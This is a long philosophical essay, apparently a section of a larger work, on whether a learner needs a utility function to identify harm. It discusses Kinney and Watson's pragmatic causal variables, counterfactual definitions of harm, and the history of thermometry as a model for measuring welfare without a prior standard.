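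The second experiment used 13,140 weeks of Pacific wind and sea temperature records that Chalupka and colleagues had studied. The original algorithm found four wind patterns, including the westerly winds that bring El Niño and an easterly pattern that brings the colder water of La Niña. For the pragmatic version, Kinney and Watson imagined an agent who strongly wants the sea to be 26°C. Its utility is about 3 at that temperature and drops almost to −1 within a third of a degree. They again set the algorithm to find four groups, but only one wind pattern stood out, an extreme form of the westerly winds, with mostly bad results for the agent. They concluded that such an agent is highly averse to El Niño and relatively unconcerned about other weather.

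These results show that the algorithm finds groups that fit its definitions, but not that the groups are good for anyone, because the experimenters made up the utilities. Kinney and Watson consider the objection that their method trivialises the problem, since an algorithm that starts with someone's interests may simply return those interests without discovering anything. They reply that scientific discovery always depends on goals. This seems right about the weather, but it is less reassuring about harm, because there the utility function must already contain much of the answer.

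The complaint goes too far for causes, though. The agent supplied a liking for Marlboro and got back a reason not to smoke, which depended on death rates it hadn't supplied. The complaint is more accurate for outcomes. Under the second rule, whether two ages at death belong together depends only on the utilities. Kinney and Watson note that the probabilities make no difference, so data on smoking couldn't change the grouping.

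### How much the learner needs to be told

Brodu's *Reconstruction of Epsilon-Machines in Predictive Frameworks and Decisional States* (2009), which Kinney and Watson cite as a related approach, first groups states that predict the same future, then merges groups that lead to the same decision under a given utility function. The utility function never requires splitting a group. Similarly, if two habits gave someone the same chance of dying at each age, and she cared only about when she died, she would have no reason to prefer either habit.

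That argument works only if the learner still treats the outcomes as distinct. Once it has merged early death with late death, it can't tell a habit that causes one from a habit that causes the other. Kinney and Watson's example therefore shows that a learner may need a utility function, or something similar, before it can sensibly group the effect variable's own values.

The learner could tell the two deaths apart without a full utility function, just by knowing that dying at 40 is usually worse than dying at 95. But knowing that a later death is always better would not show that smoking is harmful in this example. Non-smokers are less likely to die before 50, but their chance of reaching 90 is also lower, at 0.1 per cent against 2.6 per cent for Marlboro smokers. Someone who cared above all about reaching 90 would have a reason to smoke. Real cigarettes have no such benefit, but a risky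 operation may well have one, if it could either kill a patient now or give her many more years. To judge cases like these, a learner needs to know how much better one outcome is than another.

The grouping also depends on how much the agent likes cigarettes. If every utility in the Marlboro row were 176 points higher, smoking Marlboro would have the highest expected utility, at 1,948. The pragmatic rule would then put not smoking in the same group as smoking other brands, even though the death rates would be unchanged.

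### Adding more downstream variables

A defender of the original method could reply that the learner had too little data. Early and late death look alike because the records end at death, and they would look different if the learner also recorded medical care, mourning and household income. Suppose a death before 50 usually costs a household a wage and a death after 90 almost never does. The ordinary rule for causes, with age at death as the cause and lost income as the effect, would then separate the two without anyone having to supply a utility function.

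This reply works up to a point, but an even simpler fix is to let the learner merge only neighbouring age ranges. Kinney and Watson don't accept that as a general policy, because some sensible groups contain values that aren't neighbours. For example, statisticians often treat very high and very low values of a test statistic alike, and a doctor might group dangerously high body temperatures with dangerously low ones. But the restriction would work for ages at death, so keeping early and late death apart doesn't by itself require utilities.

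Extra variables make the learner separate far too many outcomes. A death in December rather than January may affect a tax return, and a death on a Friday may delay a funeral. If the learner records all of this, it will separate deaths by month and weekday as well as by age. Because the rule groups outcomes only when their effects are exactly equal, each new downstream variable can split a group, and Chalupka acknowledges that macro-variables may turn out barely coarser than the measurements they summarise. A tolerance would restore some groups, but it would ignore small differences even when they were important. A designer could instead record only medical care, mourning and income, but choosing these over tax returns takes the same judgement about what matters that the extra variables were meant to replace.

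The new variables also don't rank the outcomes. Early deaths may bring more mourning and late deaths more years of medical care, but the figures don't show which of these marks the worse outcome. And most of the variables concern other people. The death of a hermit with no family, income or doctor would affect everyone else in much the same way at 40 as at 95, but at 40 he would lose 55 years of life. The data included his age at death from the start, but they gave no reason to count those years as a loss to him.

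*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) suggests a more general way to put this. It proposes a condition linking causal graphs to utilities, on which value flows from effects back to their causes. A lost wage may be bad because the children go without something, and that may be bad because of how it affects them later. Adding variables makes this chain longer but can't supply the value that flows back along it, so something in the chain has to be good or bad in itself.

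Philosophers of science have looked for standards for choosing variables that don't rely on anyone's values. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, argues that some choices are better than others for causal analysis and defends several criteria. Woodward has discussed proportionality, a standard that favours describing a cause at the level most informative about when its effect will occur. If a pigeon pecks at all and only red targets, "red" is a better description of the cause than "scarlet", because the pigeon pecks at other reds too. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, replies that Woodward's theory of explanation lacks effective constraints on variables, so it either fails to favour high-level explanations or recommends overly abstract ones. Even if Woodward is right, proportionality helps to describe the cause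 of an effect someone has already chosen to explain, such as pecking, but doesn't determine which effects are worth choosing.

### Where the utilities come from

Kinney and Watson note in a footnote that the utilities can come from data on an agent's preferences between combinations of cause and effect. Later work suggests that everyday speech also carries some of this information. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Tell Me Your (Cognitive) Budget, and I'll Tell You What You Value*, compare the claim that living in a neighbourhood with many families increases bicycle purchases with the same claim about an affluent neighbourhood. A speaker who adds "affluent" may be revealing that affluence matters to her decisions. In four experiments with 1,323 participants, they found evidence that people who know what data a speaker has, and how detailed her claim is, can infer something about her values. A learner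 could perhaps infer some of people's priorities in the same way, from the categories they already use.

Both sources show what someone prefers or pays attention to, which may differ from what is good for her. The smoker in the example values dying in her seventies or eighties 100 points more if she has smoked Marlboro than if she has never smoked. Those points might reflect real enjoyment or only a craving like the one Parfit's drug creates, and her preferences could be the same in either case.

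## Two treatments with the same death rate: what formal definitions of harm assume

A few researchers have written definitions of harm exact enough for a computer to apply, and all of these definitions need a utility function. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent.

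Treatment 1 has no effect on 40 of every 100 patients, and the disease kills half of those 40, so 20 die. On treatment 2, 20 of every 100 patients also die. A trial comparing death rates would find no difference, but according to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour treatment 1 because nobody who dies on it would have lived without it.

### Who would have lived without treatment

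To compare the treatments in this way, we need to know what would have happened to each patient without treatment. Richens and colleagues give their imaginary patients three independent traits. Half of the patients are robust and recover without treatment, 40 per cent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 per cent are allergic to treatment 2. Patients on treatment 1 die if they are resistant and not robust, and patients on treatment 2 die if they are allergic. The table shows the results for 100 patients on each treatment.

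| Patients who | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Live, and would have lived untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Live, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |

The third row gives the harm, which is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 per patient for treatment 2.

The general definition builds on the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms someone if she would have been better off without it. In simplified notation, the harm done by an action a that led to outcome y is

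h(a, y) = Σ P(y\* | a, y) · max{0, U(ā, y\*) − U(a, y)}, summed over every y\*.

Here ā is a default action used as the baseline, and y\* is an outcome it might have led to. P(y\* | a, y) is the chance that ā would have led to y\*, given what actually happened, and U is the person's utility. The "max" turns negative numbers into zero, so the formula counts losses and ignores gains. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. In the example, the default action is no treatment, and U is 1 for living and 0 for dying.

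Richens and colleagues then prove that

EU(a) − EU(ā) = expected benefit − expected harm,

where EU is expected utility. The proof is short. Any change in a person's utility is either a gain or a loss, so benefit minus harm is simply the change, and averaging over people gives the theorem. Both treatments raise the survival rate from 0.5 to 0.8, a change of 0.3. For treatment 1 this is 0.3 of benefit and no harm, and for treatment 2 it is 0.4 of benefit minus 0.1 of harm.

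An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between the treatments. Richens and colleagues make it prefer treatment 1 by subtracting λ times the harm from the utility, where λ measures how averse the agent is to causing harm. Any λ above zero is enough here, but in other cases its size matters. Suppose an improved treatment 2 cured 90 per cent of patients and killed 10 per cent, so that its harm fell to 0.05. An agent with λ above 2 would still choose treatment 1, although twice as many patients would die under it. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) warns policy-makers that when the outcome is death, rules that give extra weight to counterfactual harm will in general let more people die.

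### What the formula needs

Richens and colleagues list the inputs to any question about harm as a causal model, a utility function and a default action.

The causal model matters because the figure of 0.1 assumes that the allergy is independent of robustness. Treatment 2 would harm nobody if the disease would have killed every allergic patient anyway, and it would harm 20 in 100 if every allergic patient were robust. The death rate would be the same in both cases, so we could learn from a trial only that the harm lies between 0 and 0.2. A trial of treatment 1 would give the same range, and we know that treatment 1 is harmless only because the example stipulates that it does nothing when it fails. We cannot observe this kind of harm directly in any experiment, because no patient can both take a treatment and go without it. But the missing knowledge is about bodies rather than welfare, and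 research into how the drugs work could supply some of it.

Nothing in the formula, however, tests whether the utility function is right. Richens and colleagues define it as the person's preferences, which a craving could distort, just as it could distort the smoker's. In their main application, which uses a model fitted to trial data on the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, they set utility equal to the improvement in patients' symptom scores. Strong aversion to harm lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day, and they found that a lower dose could reduce harm by 90 per cent while giving up only 2 per cent of the treatment's effect. But "harm" here means having worse symptoms than one would have had without the drug, so side effects that the symptom scale doesn't record are not counted.

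The choice of default action can change whether an action counts as harmful, even when everything else stays the same. Suppose clinical guidelines require a doctor to give treatment 1, but the doctor does nothing and the patient dies. The natural default is treatment 1, which would have saved 60 per cent of such patients, so the harm is 0.6. If the person who does nothing is instead a passer-by with no duty to the patient, the natural default is doing nothing, and the harm is zero.

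Some cases need an input beyond the causal model. In one, a thief takes one of Bob's two dollars just before a more skilful thief would have taken both. In another, someone shoots a captive dead to spare him from being tortured to death. Both victims end up better off than they otherwise would have, and the same causal model describes both cases. Yet most people would probably say that the thief harmed Bob, and some philosophers argue that the shooter did not harm the captive. Richens and colleagues get both results by leaving out what the second thief would have done and including what the torturer would have done. They decide what to leave out by asking which harm people have in mind. This comes close to the circularity in the objection, because they must make a judgement about harm before the formula can give a verdict on it.

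### A default level of utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default utility, a level that the person's outcome should reach. An event harms someone on their account if it meets two conditions:

- The outcome's utility is below the default.
- The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

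They acknowledge that, for the definition, "we are just given the model, including utility function and default value". They usually use the utility function of the person affected but allow others. In deciding whether a parent harms a child by refusing it ice cream, for instance, one might use the parent's idea of what is good for the child.

In one of their examples, a customer decides not to tip a waiter. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, a reasonable default is that the waiter receives a tip, so the customer harms him by not tipping. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the default is no tip, so the customer only fails to benefit him. The causal structure and the utilities can be the same in both countries.

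This case is awkward for the circularity objection as well as for the definition. Even with a complete and correct theory of welfare, we could not determine whether the customer harmed the waiter, because the waiter could lose exactly as much welfare in Paris as in Chicago. The two cities differ in what he is entitled to expect. The objection is that someone has to specify welfare, but to reach this verdict they also have to specify a norm about tipping.

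The two accounts can also give different results for the opening example. Beckers and colleagues compare what happened with any available alternative, not just with a default action. Suppose the doctor can give either treatment or neither, and the default utility is that of surviving. Then treatment 1 harms a patient who dies on it if treatment 2 would have saved her. In Richens and colleagues' model, 20 in every 100 patients die on treatment 1, and treatment 2 would have saved 80 per cent of them, or 16. Treatment 1 would likewise have saved 16 of the 20 who die on treatment 2, so the two treatments are equally harmful on this account. Richens and colleagues object that people normally call a drug less effective, not harmful, when another drug would have worked better. That seems right about ordinary usage. Both sides agree that living is better than dying, and their dispute is over which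 comparison to make.

### Utility as a column in the data

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can infer about an AI's beliefs from its decisions and their results, including its belief about how much harm a decision will cause. They represent a person's welfare by a variable that is either 0 or 1 and assume that experiments record it, so they treat welfare as something already measured, like blood pressure. An observer can then narrow the AI's estimate of harm to a range.

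Bellot and colleagues relax a related assumption in a later example. A medical AI pursues its own notion of health, while observers record a biological marker of the disease. The observers can still learn something about which treatment the AI prefers if they know that it nearly always counts a patient as healthy when the marker indicates health, but they learn nothing if they don't know how the two are related. Anyone who used the marker to measure harm would likewise need some idea of how closely it followed the patient's welfare, which the marker's readings alone couldn't provide.

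### How far an ordering goes

This seems to confirm the objection, because the definitions calculate harm from welfare. A learner that used them would still need someone to supply information about welfare, though a very small amount can be enough.

In the opening example, we could replace 1 and 0 with any other numbers, and treatment 1 would still cause no harm and treatment 2 would still cause some, as long as living gets the higher number. The gap between living and dying could even differ from patient to patient, as long as each is better off alive. So we need only the comparison that separated cyanide from carrots to reach this verdict. The learner also learns from it that one patient in ten dies from treatment 2 but would otherwise have lived, which nobody put into the utility function.

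*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the harm rate, the share of people who end up worse off than they would have under another action, from the harm value, which measures how much they lose. The rate requires only an ordering of outcomes, while the value requires magnitudes. Beckers and colleagues' two conditions also require only an ordering that includes the default, because they depend on whether one utility is lower than another, not on the size of the difference. Their companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), requires magnitudes because it measures harm as the shortfall from the default or from the alternative outcome, whichever is lower. If the default is a 20 per cent tip and utility is the size of the tip, leaving 5 per cent does 0.15 of harm, even if the customer could have left 50 per cent.

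In another of Beckers and colleagues' examples, Betty is drowning and Veronica pulls her out by the arm, which breaks. If Veronica's only alternative was to let her drown, any utility function that ranks drowning below rescue implies that Veronica did not harm her. If Veronica could have rescued her without breaking the arm, the verdict depends on the default, not on how bad a broken arm is. The broken arm is a harm if the default is an uninjured rescue, but not if the default is drowning. Beckers and colleagues think drowning is quite a defensible default, since getting out alive was presumably all that mattered to Betty.

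The ordering can also be partial, ranking some pairs of outcomes but not others. People may never agree whether it is worse to lose one's sight or one's hearing, but they can still agree that a drug harms someone if it kills her when she would otherwise have lived a life she valued, even if blind or deaf. A learner needs to rank only the pairs of outcomes it has to compare in its cases.

Richens and colleagues consider agents that score actions only by what happens, not by what would have happened otherwise. They prove that for any such score, some change in how the world produces outcomes will make the agent needlessly harmful, meaning that another action would have given at least as much expected utility with less harm. This is because two worlds can have the same death rates but different amounts of harm, as with treatment 2, whose harm can range from 0 to 0.2. A score based on outcomes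 alone must rank the actions identically in both worlds. The theorem holds for any utility function, provided that there are a default action and two others, and that the best outcome of each of the three is better than the worst outcome of either of the others.

### Where an ordering runs out

Even with only two outcomes, someone who weighs harms more heavily than benefits has to say how much more heavily. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, discuss an example in which a player of Russian roulette can choose between a gun with a one in six chance of killing him and a gun with a one in seven chance. If the two chances are independent, switching to the safer gun would save him in 14 per cent of cases and kill him in 12 per cent. A rule that gives a death caused by switching twice the weight of a life saved by it therefore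 recommends the more dangerous gun, which is absurd.

Koch and colleagues then apply the same numbers to a judge deciding whether to release people before trial or impose bail, which may mean detaining them. Bail prevents rearrest for 14 per cent of them and causes it for another 12 per cent. Here it is not absurd to give double weight to the harm the state does. They conclude that a utility function expresses the decision-maker's preferences and has to suit the setting. If so, the arithmetic alone is not enough to determine whether the extra weight is reasonable caution, as with the judge, or a mistake, as with the gambler.

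With more than two outcomes, a ranking can fail even when everyone accepts it. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in a counter-argument also called *Counterfactual Harm*, imagine patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active. They rank six outcomes from worst to best: death within a year, tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics, tuberculosis that resists weak ones, latent tuberculosis, a cure with side effects, and a cure without them. The table gives the results of three options and their expected utilities on three scales that all follow this ranking.

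| | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | 1/6 die, 5/6 stay latent | 1/2 resist strong drugs, 1/2 cured with side effects | 5/6 resist weak drugs, 1/6 cured without side effects |
| Scale 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Scale 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Scale 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

Counting how many patients do better or worse under each option doesn't rank the options, because the comparisons form a cycle. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, at least two thirds do better with no treatment than on weak antibiotics, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. The count gives avoiding death the same weight as avoiding nausea.

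Koch and colleagues reply that such circular preferences needn't be irrational. They prove that these preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if they range over what would have happened under every option, not just what did happen. This defends caring about counterfactual harm as coherent, but anyone who does so must still supply the utilities.

An agreed ranking of outcomes would settle the choice if one option gave patients at least as good a chance as the others of reaching every level on the list, but none of the three does. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics raise the chance of surviving the year from five sixths to certainty, but they lower the chance of ending up with latent tuberculosis or something better from five sixths to a half. Sawant and Stensrud recommend fixing a utility function and comparing expected utilities, which always gives a consistent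 ranking. They also show that the three options can come out in any order, depending on the function. On the second scale in the table, strong antibiotics are best and no treatment is worst, and on the third scale the reverse is true. Two doctors who each used one of these scales would agree about which of any two outcomes was better but disagree about how much worse resistant tuberculosis is than latent tuberculosis, and no ranking of the outcomes could settle that disagreement.

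## Temperature: measuring a quantity before any trusted instrument existed

No one can apply any formal definition of harm without first supplying utilities, or at least a ranking of outcomes. Scientists trying to measure temperature once lacked a standard in much the same way. In 1600 nobody had a thermometer they had good reason to trust, or a theory of heat from which to build one. Scientists got from there to modern thermometers without first settling what temperature was, so thermometry is the best-known success for people who think a rough standard can be used to develop a better one.

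### Why nobody could check the first thermometers

A mercury thermometer directly measures only the height of its mercury column. Its maker marks the height in melting ice as 0 and in boiling water as 100, then divides the space between into a hundred equal parts. Calling the halfway mark 50 degrees assumes that mercury expands by the same amount for every degree.

Hasok Chang described the difficulty in an interview for The HPS Podcast, *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*. To check whether mercury expands evenly with temperature, one would plot its volume against the true temperature and see whether the line is straight, but finding the true temperature requires a thermometer one already trusts. A theory of heat might predict how mercury expands, but physicists would need a thermometer to test the theory. Chang said he was completely stuck on this problem, and his book *Inventing Temperature*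 (2004) grew out of it.

He calls it the problem of nomic measurement, or measurement that relies on a law. NYU's lecture slides on the book, *Inventing Temperature*, give the general form. Someone wants to measure X but can observe only Y, so she needs a law X = f(Y). She can't discover f by experiment, because she would need to know the values of both X and Y. If X is welfare and Y is a blood test result, this is the version of the circularity objection that concerns evidence.

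The problem was harder to ignore because different liquids expand differently. The table compares three thermometers whose makers set them to agree at both fixed points.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Experimenters had to find out which vessels and conditions gave steady readings before they could use the boiling point of water as a fixed point. According to the NYU slides, pure water at normal atmospheric pressure once did not boil until it reached 112.2°C. The slides also list six kinds of behaviour that might count as boiling, from a steady stream of bubbles to an explosion.

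Some philosophers have denied that one choice of thermometer could be more correct than another. Tal (2013) explains in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* that Ernst Mach thought there was no fact about which fluid expands most evenly until people chose one as the standard. The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed defining each quantity by the operation that measures it, so that rulers and electromagnetic pulses would strictly measure two quantities, length-1 and length-2. By the same reasoning, mercury and alcohol thermometers would measure two different temperatures, and neither could be wrong. A designer could likewise define welfare as the score on a questionnaire, but then no score could be mistaken, even if the people who scored well were miserable. Tal objects that experiments constrained the choice of thermometer by showing that some fluids gave more reproducible readings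 than others.

### From the hand to the thermoscope

People first judged temperature by touch. They then noticed that liquid in a glass tube rose when they felt warmer and fell when they felt colder. Such a tube, without numbers, is called a thermoscope. At first, the only reason to trust it was that it roughly matched what people felt.

People later trusted the thermoscope over their own sense of warmth. Caves feel warmer in winter than in summer, but a thermoscope in a cave reads higher in summer, as Isaac (2019) notes in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*. Chang's example is an old experiment in which someone puts one hand in a bucket of hot water and the other in a bucket of cold, waits, and then puts both in a bucket of lukewarm water. The lukewarm water feels cold to the hand that was in hot water and warm to the other, but a thermoscope in it gives a single reading.

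An instrument chosen for agreeing with sensation could still show that sensation was wrong, because the agreement only had to be rough. The buckets reveal a fault in sensation even without an instrument, since the person knows that both hands are in the same water. Nothing proved that the thermoscope was right about caves, but people preferred it because its readings were more consistent, and because anyone who still trusted the skin would have had to explain why a cave's warmth depended on where the visitor had just been.

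Chang distinguishes two kinds of progress in such a process. In enrichment, people keep the old standard and add to it, as they did when they put numbers on the thermoscope. In self-correction, they use the old standard to reach results that make them change it. He compares self-correction to looking at his scratched glasses through those same glasses, which work well enough for him to see the scratches.

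### Two attempts to prove a thermometer right

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc published a test of thermometer liquids that used mixtures of water. He reasoned that equal amounts of ice-cold and boiling water, mixed without losing heat, must end up at a temperature halfway between the two. On his scale water froze at 0 and boiled at 80, so halfway was 40. In such a mixture, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an olive oil thermometer 37.8, an alcohol thermometer 33.7 and a water thermometer 19.2. De Luc concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers.

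De Luc's calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree it warms. John Dalton, working from a different theory of heat, argued that the mixture must be hotter than De Luc had calculated. René-Just Haüy's theory implied that it must be cooler, in which case the mercury thermometer's reading of 38.6 might have been exactly right. Measuring how much heat water takes at each degree would have settled the disagreement, but that again required a thermometer.

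Pierre-Simon Laplace tried to prove the case for air from theory in 1821. He held that heat was a fluid called caloric, whose particles repelled each other. If a gas has density ρ and each of its molecules holds an amount c of free caloric, he argued, then its pressure P and temperature T are

P = K₁ρ²c² and T = K₂ρc²,

where K₁ and K₂ are constants. Dividing the first equation by the second gives P = (K₁/K₂)ρT. At constant pressure, the volume of a gas is therefore proportional to its temperature, and an air thermometer is exact. Physicists later abandoned caloric, but Laplace's last equation has the same form as the modern law for an ideal gas. He had reached a good answer from false premises, and nobody at the time could check the premises.

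### Regnault's test

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault applied a more modest test to thermometers, which he called comparability. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must agree with each other. The test assumes no theory of heat, only what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a body has just one temperature at a time. Chang thinks neither logic nor experience can justify this principle, but nobody had a use for a concept of temperature that violated it.

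Regnault compared mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass. The table gives his readings for two of them beside those of an air thermometer.

| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

In the last row the two mercury thermometers are 6.5 degrees apart. Regnault could tell, without knowing the true temperature, that at least one was wrong. He then compared two thermometers that held air at different densities, and they stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 degrees. Not all gases agreed this closely, since a thermometer containing sulphuric acid gas differed from an air thermometer by almost 3 degrees near 320. Because the air thermometers agreed with each other much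 better than the mercury ones did, Regnault decided to use only air thermometers above 100 degrees.

Regnault had just discredited mercury thermometers, yet he used one inside his own air thermometer to find the temperature of the air in its thin connecting tubes. Chang defends this apparent cheating on the grounds that the tubes held little air and stayed at temperatures where mercury was fairly reliable. The test also depended only on whether the final readings agreed, not on how Regnault had justified each step towards them.

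Comparability can rule a thermometer out, but it can't show that it is right. Several types might have passed and still disagreed with each other, or none might have passed. All air thermometers could also have shared an error, and Regnault did not establish that air expands evenly. He could always have varied something else, such as the shape of the bulb. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026), he had to judge when the agreement was good enough to support further work.

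### A definition that came last

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, gave temperature a theoretical definition in the mid-nineteenth century, when thermometers had been in use for about two hundred years. He defined absolute temperature by the relation between heat and work in an ideal engine, so the definition does not depend on how any particular substance expands. But nobody can build an ideal engine, so physicists had to connect the definition to real gases, which follow the ideal-gas law only approximately. They used ordinary thermometers to measure how far the gases departed from that law, then used the results to correct the thermometers. The NYU slides list this among Chang's examples of self-correction.

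A smaller example shows how a loop like this can converge. Daniel Fahrenheit wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two fluids, but the vessel's temperature affected the result. To avoid this, the vessel had to start at the temperature of the mixture, the quantity he was trying to measure. Chang suggests starting with the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two fluids, measuring the mixture, setting the vessel to that reading and repeating the experiment.

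Suppose the correct reading is 40 degrees and the vessel pulls each reading a fifth of the way towards its own starting temperature. If the vessel starts at 50, the first reading is 42. Starting the vessel at 42 gives 40.4, and starting it at 40.4 gives 40.08. If the vessel had started at 70, the readings would have been 46, 41.2 and 40.24. The experimenter doesn't need to know the correct reading or make a good first guess, because the error shrinks to a fifth of its size each time.

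Fahrenheit's loop follows one rule throughout, but Chang stresses that in epistemic iteration no rule leads from one stage to the next. Nothing about a thermoscope implied that someone should put numbers on it. Chang also accepts that the process can reach a dead end, as he thinks alchemy did, and have to begin again from a different starting point.

### The driver who trusted her fuel gauge

If people may use a standard to improve itself, they might also use it to confirm its own accuracy. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel gives the example of Roxanne, a driver whose fuel gauge is accurate, although she has no reason to think so. When the gauge reads full, she concludes that the tank is full, and then that the gauge was right on this occasion. After doing this every day for weeks, she concludes from its perfect record that the gauge is reliable.

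Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, objects that this is a "no-lose investigation", because Roxanne can work out before she starts that her method may support the gauge but will never count against it. Titelbaum compares her to a king who wants to know whether his jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if he has any and convincing inventions if he doesn't. Even if every story turns out to be true, the king has learned nothing from hearing them. Roxanne could have learned something by putting a dipstick in the tank, because its reading might have differed from the gauge's.

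Relying on what one is testing is not always a mistake, though. Titelbaum points out that our reasons for trusting our senses presumably include things we learned through our senses. The philosopher Clark Glymour also used the word "bootstrapping", but for a respectable method in which scientists use a theory to test parts of that same theory. He required that the evidence could have contradicted the hypothesis. As van Fraassen recounts in *Theory Comparison and Relevant Evidence*, astronomers in the seventeenth century could confirm Kepler's first law of planetary motion only by using his second, and vice versa. Their reasoning was circular, but the observed positions of the planets could still have failed to fit the laws.

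Rosenkrantz, in *Why Glymour Is a Bayesian*, discusses the hypothesis that planets farther from the centre of motion take longer to go round, which could be tested in Copernicus's system but not in Ptolemy's. Ptolemaic astronomers, who put the Earth at the centre, could not work out the relative sizes of the orbits. They assumed the hypothesis and used it to put the planets in order, so no observation could count against it. Copernican astronomers could work out that Venus has a wider orbit than Mercury from how far each planet appears to stray from the Sun. If the hypothesis is right, Venus should take longer to go round. It does, but observations could have shown otherwise.

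Glymour's attempt to define his condition formally failed, and he accepted in *Revisions of Bootstrap Testing* that David Christensen had found counterexamples to the definition. But the informal condition is enough to distinguish Regnault from Roxanne, and Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, argue that fairly modest restrictions drawn from this older debate block reasoning like hers. Glymour's condition suggests asking of any measure of welfare whether the procedure could have shown its own standard to be wrong.

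Comparing instruments of the same type can reveal some errors but not others. Suppose Roxanne fitted a second gauge of the same make. If one of them stuck, she would see them disagree, but if the factory had set both to read a quarter of a tank too high, they would still agree. Similarly, Regnault's test could reveal errors that depended on the glass or on the density of the air, but not an error that every air thermometer shared.

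Errors can also lie outside the range anyone has checked. The explorer Johann Georg Gmelin recorded a temperature of −120°F in Siberia in the eighteenth century, but the mercury in his thermometer had frozen, which made it shrink much further than the cold alone would have. Jalloh (2024), in *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement*, discusses the worry that two instruments may agree wherever both work but diverge where only one does. Scientists usually have to assume that both measure the same quantity. Jalloh argues that physics offers a partial check, because two quantities can be the same only if they have the same dimension, such as mass or length. Passing the check doesn't prove that they are the same, since energy and torque have the same dimension but are different quantities.

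### Whether thermometers found something real

Chang judges the progress in this history by features that people can assess, such as consistency, precision and scope. He doesn't think it brought scientists measurably closer to the truth, because nobody can compare thermometer readings with temperature itself. Bas van Fraassen similarly rejects an "impossible god-like view" from which someone could see nature, theory and measurement separately and check whether they match. Both think a measurement succeeds when it fits with everything else that people know and do.

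Isaac accepts their account of the history but thinks they concede too much. He argues that measurement can reveal fixed points, meaning stable features of the world that don't depend on our interests. The evidence for fixed points is that methods with different assumptions converge on the same value, and that repeated measurements agree more and more closely.

His main example is Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a mole, which is a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin calculated it from Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid. Robert Millikan measured the charge of a single electron with drops of oil, then divided the known charge of a mole of electrons by that charge. The jittering that Perrin used was a nuisance in Millikan's experiment. Other physicists used the glow of hot bodies or the blue of the sky. All of these methods relied on the assumption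 that matter consists of particles, so their agreement was not independent evidence that it does, but none relied on an assumed value for Avogadro's number. Early measurements gave two or three significant figures, and different methods often agreed only on the order of magnitude. Millikan had the number to four figures by 1911, and by 2014 physicists had it to at least nine.

A sceptic might reply that people can make any results coherent by redrawing their categories. Isaac agrees that this is possible in classification. Zoologists who find that guinea pigs don't fit well among the rodents can widen or narrow the category. But if two methods give values 5 per cent apart, renaming what they measure doesn't change the gap. The physicists could still say that the methods measured different quantities, as Bridgman might have done, but then they would have to give up the claim that the methods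 converged.

Isaac seems right that agreement to nine figures needs some explanation beyond the habits of physicists. But his argument would be hard to use for welfare. It applies only to scales on which the distances between values mean something, so even a ranking of lives that everyone accepted would not give fixed points in Isaac's sense. Convergence also doesn't establish what a stable value measures, since different methods of measuring someone's height converge very well without measuring welfare.

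Chang's more cautious view is enough to answer part of the circularity objection. Whether or not thermometers measure something independent of us, scientists began with a standard that nobody had justified, found errors in it and replaced it. They could learn before they had settled the effect variable, but they needed some prior judgements, including that a bath of water has one temperature and that consistent readings are better than inconsistent ones.

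### What temperature had that welfare may lack

Regnault could compare two thermometers by putting them in the same bath, and researchers can run a version of his test for welfare by giving two questionnaires to the same person on the same day. But ice melts at the same temperature in Paris as in Geneva, and welfare researchers have no comparable condition that anyone can reproduce and that everyone agrees is at a certain level of welfare. Even death isn't an agreed bottom of the scale, because some people in severe pain would rather die, and on some theories this means a life can go lower.

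The principle of single value is also less secure for welfare than for temperature. A cup of tea can't be at both 60 and 80 degrees, but a person's friendships may be going well while her health is failing. An objective list theorist may deny that any single number can represent her welfare overall. If that is right, two measures of her welfare could disagree without either being wrong, and a researcher who applied Regnault's test would reject them both.

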